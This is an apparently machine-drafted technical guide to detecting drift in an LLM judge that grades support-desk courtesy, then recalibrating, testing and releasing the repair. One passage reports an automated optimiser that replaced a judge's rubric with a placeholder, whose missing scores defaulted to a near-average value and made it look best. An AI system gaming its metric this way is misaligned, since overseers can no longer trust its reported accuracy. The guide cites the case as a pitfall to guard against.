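Reviewers re-grade old conversations that are mixed, unmarked, into their current batches. The four failures in the first two columns of the table represent ordinary inconsistency. The desk should also include old discourteous conversations, because a more lenient standard would show up in their grades.

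The desk can also bet on the re-grading. If reviewers normally fail 2% of the old courteous conversations and the desk wants to detect a rise to 8.5%, it can multiply the stake by 4.25 for each failure and 0.93 for each pass. If the standard had already changed when the betting began, the stake would reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about 60 re-graded conversations on average, or about six weeks at ten a week.

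Two causes can occur together, for example if a supplier updates the model in the same month that the desk rewrites its rule on blaming customers. An alarm from the anchors shows that the judge changed but doesn't rule out the other causes, so the desk should run all three checks before deciding what to repair.

### When to refresh the anchors

Li acknowledges that disagreement between the judge and the anchors is harder to interpret when the human standard changes, and suggests periodically re-labelling the anchors under the current standard. How often to do this is an open question. The desk has good reason to refresh the anchors after rewriting a rule, after blind re-grading shows that reviewers now grade differently, or when the anchors no longer cover a large part of its work.

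Replacing anchors too often can hide a gradual decline in the judge, because each new set needs a new normal miss rate. If the judge's miss rate rose from 25% to 30% and then to 35%, and the desk reset the normal rate each time, the betting process might never raise an alarm. The desk should check every new normal rate against its fixed minimum for sensitivity, and investigate any outstanding alarm before replacing the anchors. Running the old and new sets side by side for a few weeks would also help the desk tell whether a different result comes from the judge or from the new anchors.

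New anchors should come from random samples of real conversations. Zhang and Yang's main anchor set was half natural proposals and half proposals chosen to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. On that set, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations, but on the other proposals the difference was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Hand-picked examples of extreme rudeness could similarly misrepresent how a new judge would treat ordinary replies.

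The desk should also keep anchors out of the judge's prompt and training data, or the judge may do better on them than on new conversations. Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix adds each week's newly labelled explanations to the data it uses to tune and validate its judges. A desk that does this needs to set its anchors aside first.

### Logging model and prompt versions

A record of every version helps the desk find the cause of an alarm quickly. For each verdict, the desk should save the date, the model's full version name, the exact prompt, the settings, the cut-off and any customer records the judge received. For each human label, it should save the reviewer, the date and the version of the written standard.

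The wording of the prompt matters. When Zhang and Yang rephrased the prompt for Mistral-Small 3.2 without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of the model's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the same rewording had no effect on the previous version of the model. A desk can identify each prompt by its hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone edits even a comma. Li's software does not run a prompt version that isn't on its list, which would also be a sensible rule for a live judge.

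A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use a hash to confirm that the weights have not changed. If a supplier runs the model, the team can request a dated version, but Zhang and Yang caution that this does not guarantee frozen weights. The log therefore cannot replace the anchors.

When the desk knows a change is coming, it can score the whole anchor set with both versions before switching, rather than wait for a betting process. It can then compare the scores conversation by conversation, because two versions may each flag 180 of the 240 discourteous anchors but miss different ones. Zhang and Yang's version of this check takes about 200 calls to the model.

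## Recalibrating the verifier and testing the repair

After an alarm, the team knows that the judge and the reviewers disagree more than they did before, but not what to change. To find out, somebody has to read the conversations on which their judgements differ.

### Sorting the disagreements

Since the desk's judge changed unnoticed, it has differed from reviewers on 50 of every 1,000 conversations, so four weekly samples of 300 contain about 60 disagreements. That is a manageable number to read, and a few causes often explain most of them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a person graded 521 fields in AI-written bibliographies and disagreed on 102. Two patterns accounted for 66 of these. In one, the judge failed any entry of the wrong type, while the person gave partial credit for a related type.

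At the support desk, each disagreement will usually have one of four causes, and only the first calls for a better judge.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error | The judge passes "Well done, you found the login page." | Change the judge |
| Reviewer's error | The reviewer overlooked an apology in the last message | Correct the label |
| Unclear standard | The rules don't say whether "As I said" blames the customer | Rewrite the rule for reviewers and judge, then regrade |
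| Missing context | The judge can't see that the company caused the double charge | Give the judge the order record |

Human reviewers can make frequent errors. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor checked summaries of 522 support cases. A judge based on GPT-4o matched the auditor better than human annotators did on almost every measure, even though each human label was the majority of three passes. The questions were more factual than questions about courtesy, such as whether a summary included what the agent had promised. Still, a team that treats every disagreement as the judge's mistake will sometimes train the judge to repeat a reviewer's error.

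Automatic repair makes bad labels more dangerous. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to improve its score on contract reviews. A bug in loading the human labels had marked some violations as compliant, so the software deleted correct rules about tax clauses because following them counted as an error.

Langfuse, a company that makes tools for evaluating AI applications, gives an example of an unclear standard. A judge has to decide whether a support conversation was escalated to a human when the customer refuses a transfer and says he will email the chief executive instead. The judge's instructions include one rule that counts contacting a person directly as escalation and another that excludes declining a transfer. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority before rewording the instructions can settle the case.

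Whoever sorts the disagreements should not know which verdict came from the judge, and should also see some conversations where the judge and reviewer agreed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which people examined 163 items where at least one of two judges had differed from a benchmark's label, plus 20 control items where both had matched it. If the person sorting the desk's cases also overturns many of the agreed verdicts, the standard probably needs attention before the judge does.

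### Moving the cut-off

The simplest repair is to change the cut-off, which suits a judge that has become too lenient or too strict but still puts conversations in roughly the right order. Suppose the desk's judge gives each conversation a rudeness score from 0 to 1 and flags anything at 0.50 or above. The table shows how the changed judge would perform with other cut-offs, per 1,000 conversations. The weekly costs again assume $10 for a missed rude reply and either $4 or $8 for a wrongful flag.

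| Cut-off | Discourteous caught, of 80 | Courteous flagged, of 920 | Weekly cost at $4 | Weekly cost at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 10 | $8,800 | $9,600 |
| 0.45 | 52 | 22 | $7,360 | $9,120 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 40 | $7,200 | $10,400 |
| 0.30 | 68 | 90 | $9,600 | $16,800 |

A cut-off of 0.40 restores the original judge's figures. Lowering it further to 0.30 catches another eight discourteous conversations but wrongly flags another 50 courteous ones. If a wrongful flag costs $8, the best of the cut-offs compared is 0.45.

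The general rule is to flag a conversation when the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it. If p is the probability that it is discourteous, that means

10p > 4(1 − p), or p > 0.29.

Of the 26 conversations scoring from 0.40 up to 0.45, eight (31%) are discourteous, so flagging them is barely worthwhile. Of the 58 scoring from 0.30 up to 0.40, only eight (14%) are discourteous. At $8 the limit rises to 0.44, so flagging is not worthwhile for either group.

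A new cut-off cannot help if the scores barely vary, as happened when Mistral-Small 3.2 graded research proposals.

### Mapping scores to human ratings

A score of 0.40 from this judge doesn't mean a 40% chance of discourtesy, but mapping the scores to probabilities would let the desk apply the cost rule directly.

Platt scaling uses a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

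where s is the judge's score. A computer chooses the a and b that make the reviewers' labels most probable. With a = 31 and b = −29.3, the curve turns the earlier example's badly inflated scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 into 0.20, 0.54 and 0.80, close to the true probabilities.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of objection. Suppose reviewers object to 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% of conversations at four rising scores, with equally many conversations at each. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and returns 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%. Isotonic regression can fit shapes that Platt's curve can't, but with few labels its steps may reflect chance variation.

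A third method, quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human rating at the same percentile. *Quantiles, Not Points* compares it with 16 other mappings, using four judge models and five collections of texts that people had rated from 1 to 5. Quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, although one other mapping reached 0.52. At the support desk, it would mean flagging the 8% of conversations with the highest rudeness scores. This guarantees the right number of flags even if the judge's scores are unrelated to courtesy, so the desk would still have to check individual verdicts.

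These mappings need few labels. When the researchers stopped after 200 labels, the error was typically 5% to 6% higher than the lowest error in the same run, and after 100 it was about 9% higher. But 200 random conversations from the desk would include only about 16 discourteous ones, so a desk where the fault is rare will probably need more labels.

All the mappings did poorly on BigGen Bench, a benchmark whose rubric changes from item to item. The paper recommends fitting a separate mapping for each quality, because a shared one would average together different relationships between the judge's ratings and people's. For example, a desk's mapping for apologies may not suit its sarcasm judge.

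### Bridge, and the limits of a mapping

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* presents a more elaborate mapping called Bridge. It assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that certain features of the text shift the judge's score. For a pass/fail verdict, the model is

Pr(reviewer says "discourteous") = σ((z − γx) / β − α).

Here z is the log-odds of the probability the judge assigns to "discourteous", x is a feature such as length, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Fitting to human labels gives estimates of α, β and γ. If γ is 0, this is Platt scaling applied to log-odds. For a graded scale, Bridge uses a separate α for each boundary between ratings.

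The researchers fitted Bridge without any features on 20 to 320 human labels and averaged the results over six judges. Bridge was more accurate and better calibrated than the raw verdicts on both BigGen Bench and pairs of chatbot replies, and it matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression. The gains on BigGen Bench are relative to the raw scores, whereas the poor results there for other mappings concern how much error remained, so the two findings are compatible.

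Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Bridge without features cannot reverse the order of two scores. Suppose the judge gives a sarcastic reply a rudeness score of 0.10 and a plain statement about a wrong password 0.60. Any cut-off that flags the sarcasm will also flag the plain statement, whichever of these mappings is used. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after mapping. A ranker has even less to gain, because these mappings cannot move a better draft above the one the ranker picked.

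Adding a feature can change which reply is rated ruder. Suppose the judge gives a brief reply log-odds of rudeness of 0.8 and a longer one 0.5, but labels show that it overrates the rudeness of brief replies by 0.6. With β = 1, the corrected values are 0.2 and 0.5, so the longer reply is now rated ruder. Bridge found differences of this kind between judges and people. All six judges undervalued longer responses, and on the chatbot pairs they overvalued bold text. However, most of Bridge's improvement in prediction came without features, and the model can correct only for features that somebody has thought to include.

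### Rewriting the instructions

If the judge gets the order wrong, the team can first try giving it the reviewers' full guidelines. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on chatbot replies to online shoppers. Their toxicity scale is close to a courtesy scale, since it gives impolite language a 3 and a polite, respectful reply a 5. With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 with human ratings, partly because it reversed the scale. With the annotators' guidelines, its alpha rose to 0.64, and Qwen 3.5 9B improved from −0.40 to 0.76. Results for bias and personalisation were mixed, so longer instructions don't always help.

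Whether a judge writes its reasons before or after its score can also affect its agreement with reference scores. Wahi revised a judge of code quality over six rounds. Four rounds of tighter definitions, extra rules and verification steps left exact agreement at or below its starting level of 46%. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons first, and agreement rose from 23 of 54 software directories to 28. A gain of five directories is weak evidence, and another model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, but the change is easy to try.

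Labelled examples can show the judge where reviewers draw the line. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. Sixteen labels per topic raised alpha by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The choice of passages to label mattered more than the number of labels. For the desk, a curt reply that reviewers barely passed and another that they barely failed would probably be more useful than ten obvious insults. Examples are not reliably better than a mapping, though, since they did poorly against the alternatives in the Bridge experiments.

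*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics that a language model had clarified without any human labels, using five judges on three benchmarks. The clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

### Netflix's rubric tuning

Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix automates the rewriting. Its writing experts and raters first built a set of about 900 explanations with human verdicts and wrote a reason for each failure. Slightly more than half of the explanations failed. Netflix has a separate judge for each of three essential criteria and tunes each judge's rubric as follows.

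1. The judge grades the training and validation examples under the current rubric, giving a verdict and a reason for each.
2. A program calculates the judge's results on the validation examples and saves the rubric if it is the best so far. Tuning ends if every result meets its target.
3. The program collects the examples on which the judge and the person gave different verdicts.
4. A second model, the meta-judge, looks at examples that both the judge and the person failed, and compares their reasons. Examples with conflicting reasons join the collection.
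5. A third model reads the collection and writes a new rubric, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit.

The process returns the saved rubric with the best validation score rather than the last one. This score combines the same three measures as Netflix's weekly check, including how often the judge rejects bad explanations for the right reason.

Netflix needs the judge's reasons to be correct because another model uses them to rewrite failed explanations. Correct reasons would also matter at a support desk. If the judge flags a sarcastic reply because it lacks an apology, the verdict is right, but the agent may add an apology and keep the sarcasm. Trained raters checked the meta-judge on 300 pairs of reasons, and it matched them 98.6% of the time. Comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, so this doesn't show that the main judge is equally accurate.

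To test whether the reasons helped, Kong and colleagues ran the same process using only mismatched verdicts. They repeated both versions eight times on each criterion, reshuffling the examples each time.

| Criterion | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller gain in bad explanations caught | Larger gain, but more good explanations rejected |
| 2 | No clear difference; the original rubric was already near its ceiling | No clear difference |
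| 3 | Every new rubric caught far fewer bad explanations, so the process kept roughly the original | Caught more bad explanations, more often for the right reason |

The third criterion provides the best evidence for collecting reasons. A verdict shows that the rubric failed on an example but not why, so a model revising the rubric has to infer the cause and can repeatedly get it wrong. Saving the best rubric prevented these errors from doing harm. Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with general-purpose prompt optimisers, so a desk could reasonably use one of those instead, provided it also receives the reviewers' reasons.

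A rubric that fits recent conversations well may do worse when the mix of conversations changes. Kleinkop and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes 12 candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one, and keeps whichever does best. In one set of trials with a GPT judge, a medium-sized version of this method had a typical error 58% lower than the original prompt's. Immediately after the mix of conversations changed, its error was 12% higher than the original's, and later updates brought it to 25% lower. All 12 combinations of judge and method in the main experiment ended ahead of the original prompt, but most did not regain their earlier lead. The best method also differed between the two judge models, so a team should test several on its own judge.

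### Retraining on new labels

A trained classifier or reward model has no instructions to edit, so if a new cut-off or mapping fails, the team has to retrain it. For a prompted judge, retraining is worth considering if the judge still ranks outputs in the wrong order after several rewrites of its instructions and the written standard has stopped changing. Every later change to the standard may require more labels.

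Janusko and colleagues tried soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains 32 strings of numbers that the model receives before the text, as if they were words. They trained on 9,615 chatbot replies and tested on 1,941. Tuning improved all four models' agreement with people on toxicity, bias and personalisation, and the tuned models also beat the same models given the full guidelines. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B did better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities.

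These gains only partly carried over to ToxiGen, a set of statements from outside customer service. The best tuned model had an alpha of 0.62 there, and the next best had 0.41. The headline results are also slightly inflated, because the researchers trained each model from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test set.

Labelling takes the most work. Three people rated each of the 9,615 replies, for a total of nearly 29,000 ratings. At 300 ratings a week, the desk would need almost two years to match that, though single replies are quicker to read than whole conversations.

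With fewer labels, a ranker may benefit more from a method in Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*. They found that judges often agree on which reply is clearer or more detailed, but give these qualities different weights when choosing the better reply. They therefore left the judges' answers about 87 qualities unchanged and learned new weights from reference choices:

Pr(A is better) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …),

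where each d records which reply has more of one quality and each w is its weight. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which four judges matched the reference choice.

| Judge | Original | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
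| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With 17 sources, even the smaller budget was more than 4,000 labels. Some reference choices came from AI systems or benchmark rules rather than people. Fine-tuning on the smaller budget made two judges worse, but fine-tuning on all the labels, about 37,500 pairs, won on three of the four. A desk could ask its ranker which draft better acknowledges the problem, which blames the customer less and which sounds warmer, then fit three weights to reviewers' choices.

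Training can also change a judge's scores a great deal without making them agree much more with human scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to grade medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the judges' scores varied about a third as much as human scores, and afterwards slightly more. The average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so the wider spread could be mistaken for better judgement.

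After retraining, the desk should refit its mapping from scores to probabilities on a random sample. If it trains a classifier on equal numbers of courteous and discourteous conversations, a score of 0.50 can correspond to a true probability of only 8% in ordinary work.

### Why a repair can look better than it is

Wahi tuned a judge on 15 software directories until it matched human scores on 80% of them. With the same instructions, agreement across all 54 directories was 52%. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that gap may come from the use of model-generated scores for the other 39, but a test that includes the tuning examples will always favour the repair.

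Testing many prompts on the same conversations causes a similar problem, even when nobody trains on those conversations. Suppose the desk tries 20 new prompts, none of which improves on the current sensitivity of 75%, on a sample with 24 discourteous conversations. If the prompts' results vary independently, the best prompt will appear to catch about 90% of the discourteous conversations. With 240 discourteous conversations, it will appear to catch about 80%. Real prompts tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

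Very small tests are common. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding examples from a pool of 20 raised a judge's average agreement from 0.80 to 0.86 on a validation set of ten. That is encouraging, but another set of ten could easily give a different result.

Software faults can also improve a verifier's measured accuracy. An optimiser in one of Wahi's early prototypes replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, and the software recorded each missing score as a 3. Because 3 was close to the human average, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric. At the support desk, software that recorded every missing verdict as "courteous" would agree with reviewers 92% of the time.

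Improving how a judge grades one quality may make it grade another less accurately. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment, training raised the judges' overall correlation with human judgement but reduced it for completeness from 0.13 to 0.08. If one support-desk judge grades both tone and accuracy, an instruction not to mark down blunt wording might also stop it from marking down a wrong refund date. The team should rerun the tests for every quality the judge grades, including those the team didn't intend to change.

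### Releasing the new version

Before starting a repair, the desk should divide its labelled conversations into three groups: one for making changes, one for choosing between versions and one for a final test. All messages from one customer's case belong in the same group. The anchor set stays separate from all three. The team should also write down what the new version has to achieve, including minimum performance on both kinds of error and in each language.

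*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) offers a reasonable example of how to handle the labels. The researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 540 examples and kept 108 others for a further check, and the annotators could not see the judge's scores. As a useful precaution, Wahi suggests showing the people or software making the repair only the overall result on held-out cases, never the individual failures. If somebody reads the failures and edits the prompt again, those cases become tuning data and the desk needs new ones.

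For the final test, both versions should score the same conversations. Suppose the desk uses 1,200 random conversations, of which reviewers found 96 discourteous.

| Discourteous conversations | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current version catches | 44 | 4 |
| Current version misses | 26 | 22 |

Sensitivity rises from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points. Its standard error is

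√[26 + 4 − (26 − 4)² / 96] / 96 = 0.052,

or about 5 points. It would be about 7 if each version had scored a different sample of the same size. If the new version also raises wrongful flags from 12 to 45 among the 1,104 courteous conversations, mistakes will cost about $7,330 a week instead of $8,800, using the $4 figure. That saving exceeds the $1,200 a week needed to pay for the repair. Somebody should still read the four conversations that only the current version caught, in case they have something in common.

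The new version can then run alongside the current one for a week without affecting anybody's score. This may reveal missing verdicts, unusual delays or a jump in flags for one product, which a test on saved conversations can miss.

A person who didn't make the repair should give final approval after reading the new instructions and a sample of the changed verdicts. In Wahi's system, a failed automatic check blocks a change even if a language model has approved it. Such checks rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds, including one that had cut a pass rate from 89% to 33%.

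Netflix keeps the previous rubric so that it can switch back. If the support desk rolls back, it has to restore the old model, prompt, cut-off and mapping together, because an old cut-off may be wrong for a new model's scores. The desk should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a fall below the minimum specificity. If the previous version is also faulty, or the supplier has withdrawn it, the safe fallback is to suspend the judge's effect on pay and have people check its flags. After a successful release, the desk needs to measure the new version's normal miss rate on the anchors before it restarts the betting process.

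### When to stop repairing

Once a judge agrees with reviewers about as well as they agree with one another, further tuning has little to offer and would mostly fit the judge to one person's habits. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether language models abandon correct positions when a user attacks them. Two people who labelled the same 30 responses had a kappa of 0.40, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.41 and 0.47. Most disagreements in the wider sample involved partial surrender, where the categories were hardest to separate.

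Similar kappas can be misleading, however. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted the outcome of an argument into four categories. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But on the cases where both people agreed, the judge gave the same answer only 45% of the time. When the researchers reduced the four categories to two, agreement on these cases rose to 85%. The desk should also check how often its judge matches unanimous reviewers, and consider asking the judge a simpler question before giving up on it.

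If the judge still fails its minimum figures after two or three properly tested repairs, the desk should go back to having people rate that quality. Adding more judges is unlikely to help. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five judges on two subjective qualities in answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. The judges agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well as people agreed with one another. The researchers estimated that the average of any number of such judges would still be further from the human ratings than a single human rater.

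The desk can withdraw only the part of the judge that fails. If the judge detects insults and blame but keeps missing sarcasm, it can continue to flag the first two while reviewers grade sarcasm in their weekly random sample. Managers would still learn roughly how common sarcasm is, but no agent's score would depend on the judge's sarcasm ratings.

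## Using an imperfect verifier: corrected rates and referral to people

A judge that has passed its final test still makes mistakes. Four in ten of the original judge's flags were wrong, and it flagged 10% of conversations when 8% were discourteous. Without changing the judge, the desk can reduce the harm from these mistakes by using human labels to correct the overall rate that managers see, and by having people decide the conversations whose scores leave the most doubt.

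### Correcting the overall rate

Let π be the true share of discourteous conversations, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge then flags a share

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

The first product is the discourteous conversations it catches, and the second is the courteous ones it wrongly flags. Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. For the desk's original judge, it gives (0.10 + 0.9565 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.9565 − 1) = 0.0565 / 0.7065, or 8%.

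The denominator, often written J, measures how well the judge separates courteous conversations from discourteous ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, assuming J is not 0. A judge with a J of 0 flags both kinds at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about courtesy.

Correcting the measured rate matters most when faults are rare. If only 1% of conversations were discourteous, the original judge would still flag about 5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where wrongful flags cause most of the error in measuring rare violations.

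The formula can also give impossible answers. An agent with two flags in 50 conversations has a flag rate of 4%. The judge wrongly flags 4.35% of courteous conversations on average, which is more than the agent's whole flag rate, so the corrected rate is −0.5%. The desk should not use the formula to adjust a single agent's score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. When a judge never flags anything, the formula cannot return a rate above zero.

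### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on estimates of the judge's error rates, so its margin of error has to include their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of conversations the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that reviewers have labelled courteous and discourteous. To stop a small sample from giving an error rate of exactly zero, they also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimated rate.

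With 300 randomly chosen labels, the desk's standard error is about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 12%. Having the judge score more conversations barely narrows this interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, ordinary confidence intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The intervals for six models' win rates were again reliable, but 18 to 27 points wide.

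To narrow the interval, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling the two classes in the ratio

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)].

For the desk, this means about 63 discourteous and 237 courteous conversations. The standard error would fall only from 1.89 to 1.83 points, too little to justify reading the nearly 800 randomly chosen conversations needed to find 63 discourteous ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

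Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's rate on all conversations and adds the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict in a labelled sample. If "discourteous" counts as 1 and "courteous" as 0, each miss contributes +1, each wrongful flag −1, and each agreement 0.

Suppose reviewers read 300 random conversations and find that the judge missed 6 discourteous ones and wrongly flagged 12 others. The reviewers' rate is then 6/300, or 2 percentage points, below the judge's. The judge flagged 10% of the week's 20,000 conversations, so the corrected estimate is 8%. This is lower than the 9% (27 of 300) that reviewers found in the sample, because the judge had flagged a slightly higher share of the sample (11%) than of the whole week.

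A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's verdicts count. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method. The λ that gives the most precise estimate is about π(1 − π)J / [p(1 − p)]. For the desk this is 0.58, and the estimate becomes 9% − 0.58 points, or 8.4%. As the judge gets worse, this λ shrinks towards 0, where the method uses only the human labels.

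The table compares the methods when the desk has 300 new random labels.

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.2 |

PPI++ makes 300 labels about as informative as 500 without a judge. A desk with a pass/fail judge can get about the same precision by weighting its sample so that flagged conversations count for exactly 10%. With very few labels the gain is less certain because estimating λ adds its own error, as Choi and colleagues point out.

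### When old labels stop working

Reusing last month's labels would save the desk work, but whether it can do so depends on what has changed. In the table below, the original judge's error rates and the average difference of −2 points come from old labels.

| What happens | True rate | Judge flags | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
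| Agents become more polite | 4% | 7.2% | 4% | 5.2% |
| The judge changes unnoticed | 8% | 5% | 0.9% | 3% |
| A new AI agent is rude in ways the judge misses half the time | 8% | 8% | 5.2% | 6% |

Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer when agents become more polite, because the judge still flags 75% of discourteous conversations and passes 95.7% of courteous ones. Lee and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only the true rate changes. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage, because the average difference depends on the proportion of courteous conversations.

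After the unnoticed change, the correction makes the error worse. The raw rate of 5% is three points too low, and the corrected rate of 0.9% is seven points too low. The formula still uses the old rate of wrongly flagged courteous conversations, 4.35%, so it treats nearly all the remaining flags as mistakes. With the changed judge's own sensitivity (50%) and specificity (98.9%), the formula gives the true rate of 8% again. Once a check on the anchor set triggers an alarm, the desk should stop reporting corrected rates until reviewers have labelled new conversations.

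The AI agent in the last row looks more polite than the human agents, although both are discourteous in 8% of conversations. According to Fiedler, using one system's error rates for another creates a bias of

[π × (difference in Se) − (1 − π) × (difference in Sp)] / J,

where π is the true rate for the system being measured and J comes from the system that supplied the error rates. Here that is 0.08 × (−0.25) / 0.71, or −2.8 points.

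Fiedler found much larger errors in a test with known answers. Two judges assessed whether the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, led to the right answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind Qwen. A Rogan-Gladen correction using error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither confidence interval included zero. Both judges accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

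PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was badly wrong. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. These checks can warn of a problem but cannot rule one out. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind although the models were almost exactly equal.

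A low J also magnifies the effect of small measurement errors on the corrected rate. If the desk overestimates the original judge's specificity by one percentage point, the corrected rate rises from 8% to 9.3%. For a judge with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, the same mistake raises it to 12.4%.

Labels from a convenient set of clear examples could easily cause a mistake of this size. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that error rates from such a set will be wrong if judges make more mistakes on the content that counts most. At a support desk, that content might be long disputes about money.

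### When human labels alone are the better buy

If the desk has new labels and already pays the judge to score every conversation, PPI++ adds precision at no extra cost. The case for Rogan-Gladen is weaker. With a large random sample of labels, Lee and colleagues show that it beats human labels alone only if

π(1 − π) ≥ [(1 − π) Sp(1 − Sp) + π Se(1 − Se)] / J².

The desk's judge fails this test because the left side is 0.074 and the right side is 0.107. At a discourtesy rate of 8%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 94% on both to pass. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena passed, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini passed on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot replies, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

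A company that would run a judge only to estimate a rate also has to count the cost of running it. Choi and colleagues calculated the price per human label above which using a judge saves money. That price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six pairs of models where a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed.

Human labels alone are also safer when J is close to 0, or when the only available error rates come from another language, product or AI agent. The Rogan-Gladen correction is most useful between human samples, when the desk has good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed.

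### Trusting the judge only when it is confident

Managers can use a corrected rate to see how common discourtesy is, but it doesn't show an agent whether a particular flag is fair. To judge individual flags, the desk has to decide which verdicts it can trust.

*Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes a way to do this for judges that compare two outputs, such as draft replies. The method first estimates how much confidence to place in the judge's choice by simulating several annotators. It prompts the judge model five times, each time with a few examples of one person's past choices, and averages the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.

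On a benchmark of chatbot replies, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10. Randomly labelled examples reduced it to 0.11, so most of the gain came from averaging varied prompts rather than from imitating real people. On summaries, real people's preferences made more difference.

The method then uses human labels to choose a confidence cut-off. It starts with the highest cut-off and works down. At each step it measures how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above the cut-off, and calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate. It stops when the bound exceeds the disagreement the user will tolerate. Suppose the desk wants 90% confidence that its ranker agrees with reviewers on at least 90% of pairs.

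| Cut-off | Pairs above it | Disagreements | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 (4.0%) | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 (6.5%) | 9.3% |
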